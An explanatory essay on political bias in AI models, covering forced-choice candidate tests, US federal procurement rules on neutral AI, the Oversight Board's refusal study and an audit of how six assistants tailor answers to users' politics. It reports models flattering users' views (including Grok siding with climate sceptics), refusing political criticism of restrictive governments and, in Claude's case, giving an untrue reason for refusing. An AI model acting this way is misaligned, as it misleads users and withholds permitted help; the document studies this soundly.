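The models could search the web, and their sources differed. Grok's results included X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to look up healthcare and abortion, while Grok tended to look up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democrat. These patterns may depend on the question. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), which traced what five models read about the Senate races, found that Grok often read the New York Times.

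Parikh later turned off web search for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok refused in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from its searches. The conclusion about GPT is convincing, but the one about Grok is less so, because the test removed search and added the names at the same time, and a model that refuses to choose may still have a preference. Even if Grok's lean does come from its searches, something must cause it to search that way. Each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. Parikh thinks this text may be hidden instructions, but nobody outside the company knows what it contains.

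OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is objective by default, and that an API test with a prompt demanding a recommendation doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users experience. OpenAI is right that the difference matters, because both companies' consumer apps refused the same question, and Princeton's audit found that ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate. But businesses build their own chatbots on the API, and McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some chatbots were recommending candidates to voters. Parikh adds that the lean could affect less direct answers, such as which issues matter most in an election, a possibility that his study didn't test and OpenAI's reply doesn't rule out.

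### Restraint or concealment

Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT to compare two Senate candidates, and it gives her a summary with no recommendation. The underlying model may consistently prefer one party. People can reasonably disagree about whether the assistant has been honest with her, since that is mostly a question of values.

On one view, this is concealment. The voter will assume that a source that states no favourite has none, and if OpenAI knows otherwise, it benefits from her mistake. It is worse if she asks directly and the assistant says it has no opinions, as OpenAI's rules allow, because that comes close to denying the preference exists.

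On the other view, an assistant that doesn't tell users which party it picks is showing proper restraint, like a judge who keeps her politics out of her rulings. A civil servant is an even closer comparison because she has to serve ministers from both parties. If she announced how she votes, some of them would start searching her briefings for bias, and she would be less useful to them without being any fairer. By the same reasoning, an assistant that told every user which party it picks in forced-choice tests would bring politics into conversations where the user only wanted to know about a candidate's tax plan.

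The comparison with civil servants and judges supports reticence only under conditions that an assistant may not meet. Ministers know that officials have political views, but some users may assume that an assistant has none. A judge publishes her reasons and can be overturned by a higher court. A minister hears from many officials with different politics, whereas all users of an assistant get advice from the same source. Above all, we trust the civil servant because she keeps her politics out of her briefings. If she had researched only the Democrat before comparing two candidates, as GPT sometimes did when Convovo demanded a choice, we would not praise her for keeping her opinions to herself.

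Whether reticence is honest depends mainly on whether the model's lean affects its ordinary answers, which researchers can test. They could ask the apps to compare candidates and check whether the model looks up both sides equally. If it does, the developer has a good case for leaving the forced-choice results out of everyday answers. The assistant still shouldn't deny having a lean. When a user asks, it can say that it doesn't recommend candidates, and that the model behind it nearly always picked Democrats when researchers insisted on a choice.

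Grok's bluntness doesn't make it more honest. People who asked it about political violence in July 2025 got a direct answer, but Grok didn't tell them that xAI had changed Grok's instructions after Musk complained. A civil servant may have private views but may not take secret orders from a party's donor. Musk gave more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms. There is no evidence that this affected Grok's answers, and the unseen text in Convovo's requests may be harmless. SpaceXAI could settle the question by publishing the text, as xAI promised to do with Grok's prompts in May 2025.

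## The US government's rule on ideologically neutral AI

Musk could change Grok's politics because he controlled the company that made it. The US government doesn't own any of the leading models, but it is a very large customer, and since July 2025 it has had a rule about the politics of the AI it buys. President Trump set out the rule in Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

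The order binds federal agencies, including the military departments and corporations that the government wholly owns. It doesn't directly bind developers, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
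- Ideological neutrality: models must not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

Trump's examples of what had gone wrong included an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and a model's answer that it would be wrong to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. People of most political views would call these failures. His definition of DEI is more contentious, because it covers the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is at least partly an empirical question, and a model that accurately summarised that research would satisfy the first principle but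 might, on a strict reading, break the second.

The exception makes the order much less strict than it first appears. If a Labor Department official asks for a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage, the model can write one because she prompted it. The words "readily accessible" loosen the order further. Trump told his budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A developer could apparently train a model to favour a higher minimum wage and still sell it to the government, provided users could easily find this out. The order therefore mainly forbids hidden political perspectives.

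The ban on building in judgments also applies only when developers do so intentionally. The GPT model that nearly always picked Democrats for Convovo might comply if nobody at OpenAI intended it to favor them.

### What vendors must disclose

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB's director (Vought, 2025), covers every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where it only encourages agencies to follow the guidance. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence.

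An agency must ask each vendor for at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. If the planned use requires it, the agency may also ask for more, such as system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests like Anthropic's paired prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order allows it to charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

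Leading developers already publish most of the four required items, so the minimum is easy to meet. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for barely scrutinising existing contracts. The complaint about self-evaluation is fair, since OpenAI used its own model to grade its own models. But if vendors don't do the testing, somebody else has to, and having officials test models for ideology could be worse.

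### How the rule changed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. The first draft, in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order. It left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can see, and allowed the government to test models against benchmarks it would not have to reveal. The June draft would have required officials to reveal the benchmarks only when penalising a vendor for bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

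Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections to the clause in August, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A milder final version took effect on 19 October. It requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective and, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments.

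| | Executive order, July 2025 | GSA draft, March 2026 | GSA clause, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological judgments | Forbidden unless the user prompts them or can readily see them | Forbidden, with no exception | No explicit ban |
| Government tests of the model | Not mentioned | At any time, with secret benchmarks | Allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Vendor's bill if it loses the contract for breaking the rule | Cost of removing the model | Reasonable cost of removing it | No more than 25 percent of the order's value |

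The last version no longer includes a written rule against ideological content, but officials can still test for it and suspend a model at any time. A vendor that wants to avoid suspension has to guess what the testers will object to.

The original principles also still apply. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language for both principles and told them that compliance was mandatory. GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so the wording of GSA's clause may change again. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

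### Choosing neutrality and having to be neutral

The government has a good case for wanting neutral models in its own offices. It buys them with everyone's taxes and uses them to serve everyone. A veteran who asks an official chatbot about her benefits can't turn to another government instead, so she has a stronger claim to impartial treatment than a ChatGPT customer who can switch to Claude. The comparison with civil servants is also strongest here, because officials use these models to do their own work.

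But a government requiring neutrality is quite different from a company choosing it, even if both rules produce the same answer on the minimum wage. OpenAI can change its rule when critics find a flaw, and its competitors can adopt different ones. Once the government requires neutrality, officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that disagrees with them can lose business. Universities lose the same freedom when legislatures impose neutrality on them, as in Ohio and Alberta. Post defended neutrality as a way for universities to avoid inviting outside control, which a government mandate imposes.

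Officials are also parties to many of the disputes. If a user asks whether the president's tariffs have raised prices, the administration has a stake in the answer. A developer's stake in AI policy is a reason for its assistant to be especially reticent on that subject, and officials are similarly poor judges of whether a model is fair to their own policies. Trump added to doubts about their impartiality when he signed the order, saying that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A later president could keep the same text and enforce it against conservative models.

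There is little direct evidence on whether the order has changed how models answer, although OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within a few months of it. Researchers could compare models released before and after July 2025 on the subjects Trump named, but developers changed so much else in that time that the order's effect would be hard to isolate.

### Purchasing power and the First Amendment

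The First Amendment stops the government from dictating what private speakers say, but gives it much more freedom over what it buys. An agency that commissions a leaflet can decide what goes in it. Using government money to control what a supplier says to other people can raise constitutional problems. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could choose which AIDS programmes to fund, but couldn't require American groups that took the money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

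A special system prompt for government users would be on the safe side of that line. Changes to training are harder to limit to government users, because developers generally sell much the same model to everyone. The order concerns how vendors have "developed" a model, so a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheapest to change the version everybody uses. Trump seemed to hope for this, as he also encouraged "all American companies" to join him in rejecting Marxism in technology.

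The government has already used its buying power against a developer. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes after the president and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was partly over whether the government could use Claude for any lawful purpose, not over political neutrality. But other vendors could still see that a disagreement with the government might lose them contracts.

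It is unclear whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to show users as expression, and reasoned that states couldn't override those choices to get a better ideological balance. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether this would hold if a company left the choices to an AI. A developer that deliberately trains a viewpoint into its model has the strongest claim that the model's answers are its own speech. The order's focus on intentional judgments is therefore legally awkward, because the First Amendment is most likely to protect those judgments.

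In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that reaches beyond government contracts. It addresses AI companies that distort their models' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. The FTC (2026) argued that this could deceive consumers who expect objectivity. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could avoid liability by truthfully disclosing its model's aims, but only if the disclosure was prominent and persistent enough to change what consumers expected.

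Part of this is ordinary consumer protection. If OpenAI broke its promise about hidden instructions in ChatGPT, users would have reason to complain whatever their politics. But the agency also relies on implicit promises, and enforcing those requires someone to decide which answers are distorted. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government can't make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) draws on *Moody* to make a First Amendment case against the proposal. A rule limited to what companies have explicitly promised would avoid most of this problem.

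### The Fairness Doctrine

The US government has required political balance from private companies before. In 1941 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, told broadcasters not to advocate causes. In 1949 it let them take positions, subject to two duties that became known as the Fairness Doctrine. Stations had to spend reasonable time on controversial issues of public importance and air contrasting views on them. They could choose the speakers and the format, and didn't have to give each side equal time. An AI assistant under the same rule could recommend a higher minimum wage as long as it also presented the case against it.

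The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969. The case involved a Pennsylvania station that had broadcast a preacher's attack on a journalist and then refused the journalist free airtime to reply. The Court reasoned that because only a limited number of stations can broadcast without interfering with each other, the government has to choose who gets a licence and may require licence holders to share the airwaves with other views.

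This reasoning doesn't transfer well to AI. A new assistant doesn't interfere with existing ones, and nobody needs a frequency to launch it. The nearest equivalent is that a few companies dominate the market, but the Court has rejected a similar argument. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them, even though the law's defenders pointed out that a handful of owners controlled much of the press.

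Broadcasters complained that the doctrine made them avoid controversy, because a station that covered a dispute might have to give away airtime or pay lawyers, while one that ignored it usually faced no penalty. The first duty was supposed to prevent this, but the FCC rarely enforced it. The FCC accepted the broadcasters' complaint in 1985 and stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987.

The evidence for the complaint is suggestive but not strong. The FCC relied heavily on incidents reported by broadcasters, who wanted the rule gone. In 1997 the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that news and talk formats had spread quickly on radio after 1987, as one would expect if the doctrine had been holding them back. But AM stations were losing music listeners to FM at the time, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute, so talk radio would probably have grown anyway.

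There is better evidence that political operatives abused the doctrine. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democrats under Kennedy and Johnson had used it to harass right-wing stations with demands for airtime. The rule was reasonably worded, but people in power could still use it against their critics. Trump's order gives officials a similar opportunity. Unlike the doctrine, it doesn't require coverage of controversial subjects, so a cautious developer could comply by having its model say as little as possible about race and sex.

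### Restrictions that reach other countries

China goes much further than the United States by prescribing political content. Since August 2023, its rules have required generative AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and have forbidden content that incites people to subvert state power. Trump's order names an ideology that models shouldn't favour but doesn't require them to support another. Developers can also still sell other models to customers outside the federal government.

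A government's restrictions can also affect people who live outside its territory. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with ten models from six companies. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. For the test, it chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026 its researchers sent each model seven requests about each of four leaders or institutions in each place, and sent each request five times. They wrote the requests in English, sent them from an Australian internet address and collected 13,524 responses.

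Two of the requests were for political criticism, in a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14 percent of these when the target was in one of the freer places and 34 percent when it was in one of the restrictive ones. For China, they refused 45 percent, according to Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026). The Board counted a flyer or limerick without any criticism as a refusal.

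The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Trump and King Charles every time it was asked, but never against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes explained that it couldn't criticise any political leader, which was untrue. A user who saw only that explanation would have mistaken the refusal for neutrality.

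The models were no more reluctant to give opinions about restrictive governments, refusing 41 percent of those requests for both groups, though the Board counted balanced answers as refusals here because it had demanded a yes or no. When the models did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries. They mentioned risk in their reasoning in 57 percent of those cases, so many of the answers look more like concern for the user's safety than support for the government.

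The same concern may explain some of the refused flyers. The Board's prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, and a model reached through an API usually can't tell where a request comes from. The request could plausibly have come from someone in Bangkok who might go to prison for the flyer. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against China, but it didn't test that request. Safety is a less convincing reason to refuse a limerick, and models refused limericks less often. Taiwan also complicates this explanation, since it had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protections for speech.

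The Board used only a few prompts and tested the models without the instructions and filters of consumer apps, and some of the models are now old. It also couldn't determine why the models behaved as they did. Developers may have been cautious about foreign laws, or the models may have absorbed the restrictions from their training data. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study in Nature, which found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models. ChatGPT said that China generally isn't considered a democracy when the researchers asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when they asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, but they expected governments to try.

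Calvert, a free-speech scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, contrasts the Board's data with the FTC's proposal, in which all but one of the examples of ideological distortion were hypothetical. The Board wants developers to publish the requests they get from governments and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. OMB's guidance already allows agencies to ask vendors about changes made to comply with other governments' regulations, but it leaves out changes made to satisfy the US federal government.

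## How six deployed assistants treat users of different politics

In the Oversight Board's test, some models criticised one government more readily than another. An assistant's answers may also differ depending on who is asking, and a test in which every question comes from the same anonymous user will miss this. Timoneda designed an audit, released in September 2026, to detect such differences.

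### Scripted users

The method comes from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the replies. Timoneda wrote scripts for users who differed only in their politics, and ran 7,500 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. (Gemma is a model from Google that anyone can download, and isn't the one behind the Gemini app.)

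In the abortion conversations, the user mentions an upcoming election and then reveals a position over several messages. The strongly conservative user calls abortion murder and wants a ban with no exceptions, while the strongly liberal one wants it "legal, full stop". Others are moderately conservative, moderately liberal or undecided, and some reveal nothing. Every user then asks whether abortion should be legal and presses twice for a direct answer. All users press in the same words, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from what they revealed earlier.

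The scripts on Catalan independence and climate change follow the same pattern. On Nazism, one user thinks history judges the Nazis too harshly and another is neutral. Timoneda also included a topic with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda preregistered the study, recording the models, scripts and main measurements before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards.

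Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer by whether it took a position and scored the positions from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in every case and 10 means legal in every case. The judges' classifications matched for 94 percent of answers, and Timoneda excluded the rest. Both judges were also among the models tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone.

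Timoneda also checked the judges against 700 hand-coded answers, but this check is only somewhat reassuring. Timoneda did the coding, and the answers came from a pilot study of an older GPT model. The judges classified most of them as refusals and scored only 145, of which 78 percent were within a point of Timoneda's score. The older model never argued for restricting abortion, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judges score conservative answers.

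### Why refusals count as results

Timoneda treats refusals, including reticent answers, as outcomes, not missing data, because a failure to answer can itself be discrimination. For example, an employer who never replies to applicants with certain names has discriminated against them, even though there are no letters to analyse.

Dropping the refusals would hide that some users got an answer and others didn't. Scoring them as 5, the middle of the scale, would count a refusal as a moderate answer. Suppose one assistant refuses everyone, another offers everyone the same compromise, and a third gives liberals answers scored 10 and conservatives answers scored 0. All three could average 5, though only the second takes a moderate position.

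Timoneda calls an assistant's pattern of behaviour its speech regime, and writes it as:

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

Here e is whether the assistant takes a position, s is the position, and τ is whatever it conveys in other ways, such as how it words a refusal. All three may depend on u, the politics the assistant infers from the conversation, and on t, the topic. If the user's politics make no difference, the expression simplifies to π(e, s, τ | t). A newspaper's editorial line works like this because every reader gets the same text.

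Timoneda distinguishes five types of regime by asking whom the assistant answers and whether the content depends on the user:

- An engager answers most people and moves towards their views, as GPT did on abortion.
- An assistant with a fixed position answers most people and tells them all the same thing, as Claude did on climate change.
- An abstainer takes no position with anyone, as Gemma did in all 900 of its answers on abortion.
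- A selective abstainer refuses most people but makes an exception for some group. Claude did this on abortion, where the exception was strong conservatives.
- A conditional engager refuses most of the time but follows the user when it does answer, as DeepSeek did on abortion.

A model can belong to different types on different topics. On Catalan independence, Claude refused to answer nearly everyone, whereas DeepSeek answered about two-thirds of the time and agreed with the user's side. DeepSeek's answers averaged 1.7 for strong unionists and 9.8 for strong supporters of independence, on a scale where 10 is full support for independence.

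### Abortion

The models differed enormously on abortion:

| Model | Refusals, all users | Took a position with strong conservatives | Took a position with strong liberals | Average position, lowest to highest user group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 76% | 90% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 16% | 26% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9% | 31% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 14% | 24% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
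| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 35% | 5% | Near the middle |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | None |

GPT didn't agree with every user, although Timoneda describes it as mirroring them all. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Its first answer to users who had revealed nothing averaged 6.8, and it moved roughly two points from there towards each side. GPT refused only 2 percent of the users who had revealed nothing, although OpenAI tells its models to describe the views on such questions without taking a stance.

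Grok accommodated only conservatives. When its answers to strong conservatives took a position, they nearly always favoured a total ban, but its answers to strong liberals averaged 4.1, slightly on the restrictive side. Mistral's answers leaned liberal for all users, though less so for conservatives.

An answer that explains both sides well and endorses neither would pass Anthropic's own 2025 test, but Timoneda would count it as a refusal. Claude's refusal rate therefore may not contradict that test, which found low refusal rates for an earlier Claude model, according to Fortune (2025).

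It is harder to explain why Claude took positions with strong conservatives so much more often than with anyone else. Some of those answers were liberal and some were conservative, so Claude wasn't simply agreeing with them. It may have been reacting to the demand for an abortion ban with no exceptions. When the user summed up their view before asking the question, all of Claude's replies argued for exceptions, such as ectopic pregnancy or rape. Even if Claude was only objecting to an extreme proposal, it didn't do the same with users who wanted no restrictions at all, so it treated the two ends of the debate differently.

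Some models that refused the final question had already favoured one side in earlier replies, which the judges scored in an analysis that wasn't preregistered. After users had summed up their views, Mistral's replies averaged 8.3 for strong liberals and 3.7 for strong conservatives. Even Gemma leaned towards strong liberals in the first three of these replies before returning to the middle, so an audit of the final question alone would have rated it perfectly impartial.

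These averages rest on few answers for every model except GPT. Claude took a position only 65 times across all the users who had revealed a view. Timoneda tested the results under the extremely harsh assumption that every refusal hid the answer least favourable to the finding, and on abortion only GPT's accommodation held. Under milder assumptions, the results for DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral also held.

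### Climate change, Nazism and pizza

An assistant should give everyone the same answer when a question is settled. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral did so on climate change. Each averaged at least 9.8 with the strongest sceptics, on a scale where 10 means that warming is mainly caused by humans and is a serious threat. Gemma stayed close to the scientific consensus when it answered, but it avoided taking a position nearly half the time with sceptics and hardly ever with anyone else.

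Grok's first answers averaged 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing, but its answers to strong climate sceptics averaged 6.8. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause warming but played down the danger. Between 22 and 31 percent sided with the sceptic, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Grok also gave weaker answers to people who doubted vaccine safety, although only one judge scored that topic. Accommodating the user is hardest to defend on climate change, because how much humans warm the planet doesn't depend on the user's values.

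All six models condemned Nazism, and they were nearly as firm with the sympathetic user as with the neutral one. Many answers to the final demand for directness were just "Yes", meaning that Nazism was evil. The judges saw each answer without the rest of the conversation, and one judge gave some of these a 0, as if the model had defended Nazism. Timoneda rightly rescored them as full condemnation.

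Every model followed the user on pizza. Claude averaged 8.2 with people who loved pineapple and 4.5 with people who hated it. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a choice, since the models can adapt to the user. But this ability doesn't show whether anyone chose the details of that restraint. Anthropic may have trained Claude to avoid taking sides on abortion without intending an exception for strong conservatives.

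Grok may also adjust its answers on one topic to the views a user expressed on another. After the abortion questions, users asked whether people should have free access to guns. When Grok took a position, it answered with a one-word "Yes" 35 percent of the time with strong opponents of abortion and never with supporters of abortion rights. None of the other models did this. The size of the effect is uncertain because the judges scored one-word answers differently, and the effect was not statistically significant in Claude's scores alone.

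### From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3

Timoneda ran the abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. Grok 3 also refused most of the time, but when it took a position, it sided with both liberal and conservative users, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives.

With Grok 4.3, the average for strong liberals fell to 4.4. (This comparison uses only GPT-5.5's scores, so the figure differs slightly from the one in the table.) The newer model took a position with strong conservatives 16 percent of the time, up from 1 percent, and these answers averaged 0.8. But moderate conservatives got less restrictive answers than before, averaging 3.6. So Grok moved right mainly because it stopped agreeing with liberals and answered conservatives more often.

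A simple average would have missed most of this change. With refusals scored as 5, Grok's average went from 5.1 to 4.7, which looks like a small shift near the centre. The change fits Musk's stated aims, but Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it. No one can repeat the February test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

### Real users and ChatGPT's memory

Timoneda reached GPT, Claude and Grok through their APIs and ran the other three models directly, so the results may not match what people see in the consumer apps. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the apps and the APIs in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). The apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average, and copying their settings in the API didn't reliably remove the gap. Their tests didn't measure political slant, but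 the results are a good reason to test the apps too.

Before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project ran a preliminary audit of 160 ChatGPT users, comparing answers with memory on and off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. They asked every question twice under each memory setting and measured how much the two answers differed in slant. Answers given under different settings differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than answers given under the same setting.

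The average shift towards the user's own party is 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an answer from the middle of the distribution to roughly the 54th percentile and is too small to notice in a single reply. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, and both came with memory on.

The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in tone or sources. It did find that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

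One of its examples shows why accommodation is hard to spot. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer leaned towards the Democrats with memory off, scoring −1.5, and scored 0 with memory on. Someone who saw only the second answer would call it balanced, but it may have been balanced only because ChatGPT had some idea of the user's politics.

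The average may be small partly because ChatGPT often hasn't inferred the user's politics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 people. Two models then wrote political explanations with and without this history, and participants rated how well each explanation reflected their views. The history made the explanations closer to a participant's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71 percent of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent. People who discuss politics with ChatGPT regularly may therefore get more slanted answers than the Princeton average suggests.

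Models adapt much more when users announce their politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, six models answered 70 to 77 percent of the most partisan survey questions more like Democrats than like Republicans. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. It rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, probably because it was already high.

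Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models and found that a model that resists a user's opinions may still adjust its answers to a description of the user's political type. Timoneda's users stated opinions but never named a party, so a model that treated them all alike might still treat a declared Republican differently.

Researchers know too little to say how often this happens in ordinary use. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team studying the question thinks it is too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias. One of the team's leaders, Adam Berinsky, still thinks voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

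### Different answers to the same question

Accommodation was never an issue in the debate about universities, because a university makes the same official statement to everyone. Critics can quote it, and members who disagree know what it says. When GPT supports abortion rights to a liberal but offers a conservative a compromise, critics have no single position to dispute. GPT may have no fixed stance on abortion, but it still isn't neutral, because its answer depends on the user's politics.

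This also makes the assistant's agreement worthless as evidence. Suppose the restaurant owner believes a higher minimum wage would destroy many jobs, and the union organiser believes it would destroy very few. Each asks an assistant, which agrees, and both become more confident. Neither has learned anything about jobs, because the assistant would have agreed with them whatever they believed, whereas an openly partisan assistant would at least have contradicted one of them.

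Accommodation therefore creates a different problem from a few assistants giving everybody the same opinion. Public debate might stay just as varied, but with each side surer that a knowledgeable source had backed it. Neither Timoneda nor the Princeton group tested this, since they measured the assistants' answers and not how those answers affected users.

Adapting to the user is often helpful. If the restaurant owner asks what a higher minimum wage would do to her business, the assistant should take her payroll into account. Her politics, however, don't affect how many jobs the country would lose. It can be hard for an assistant to use what it knows about her business without also being influenced by her likely politics, since owning a restaurant is a clue to how she votes. Turning memory off would reduce that risk, but she would also lose the useful advice.

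Treating users alike is also not enough to make an assistant neutral. An assistant that told everyone to support a total ban on abortion would pass any test that only compared users. A developer has to check both that an assistant's answers are fair to each side and that users with different politics get the same answers. A university's critics can check its neutrality by reading its statements, but someone using an assistant sees only their own conversation. Developers and auditors therefore have to make the comparison, and they can run the same scripts on every new version, as Timoneda did with Grok.

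## A test of neutrality by approval from both sides, and its rivals

Anyone who wants to check whether an assistant is fair to both sides needs a standard of fairness. Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no assistant can fully meet one. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why it is out of reach:

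- Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody shares.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can verify that an answer is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
- Models learn from biased text and biased raters. Their answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

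Some of these arguments prove less than the title suggests. An assistant that recommends a modest rise in the minimum wage has taken a moderate position, but one that gives the case for and against a rise hasn't recommended anything. Wood made the same complaint about silence at universities, and he was right that no policy on speaking affects both sides equally. But neutrality could mean treating both sides' arguments alike, whatever the consequences, just as a referee doesn't take sides by making a correct decision that makes one team lose.

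Tolerance is a value, but most people on both sides of the minimum-wage debate accept it, so an assistant can rely on it without favouring either. Fisher and colleagues concede that a limited kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept its underlying values. Biased training data makes neutrality difficult, and perfect neutrality is probably impossible. But we can still tell which assistants are more neutral, just as we can tell which judges are more impartial even though none can be perfectly so.

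Fisher and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it at three levels:

- **One answer.** An assistant can refuse, offer related information without answering, present every reasonable view, or label its answer as biased.
- **One system.** It can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or disclose its leanings, perhaps on a "political nutrition label" like the ones on food.
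- **All systems together.** Many assistants with different biases can coexist, so that users can compare them or choose the one that suits them.

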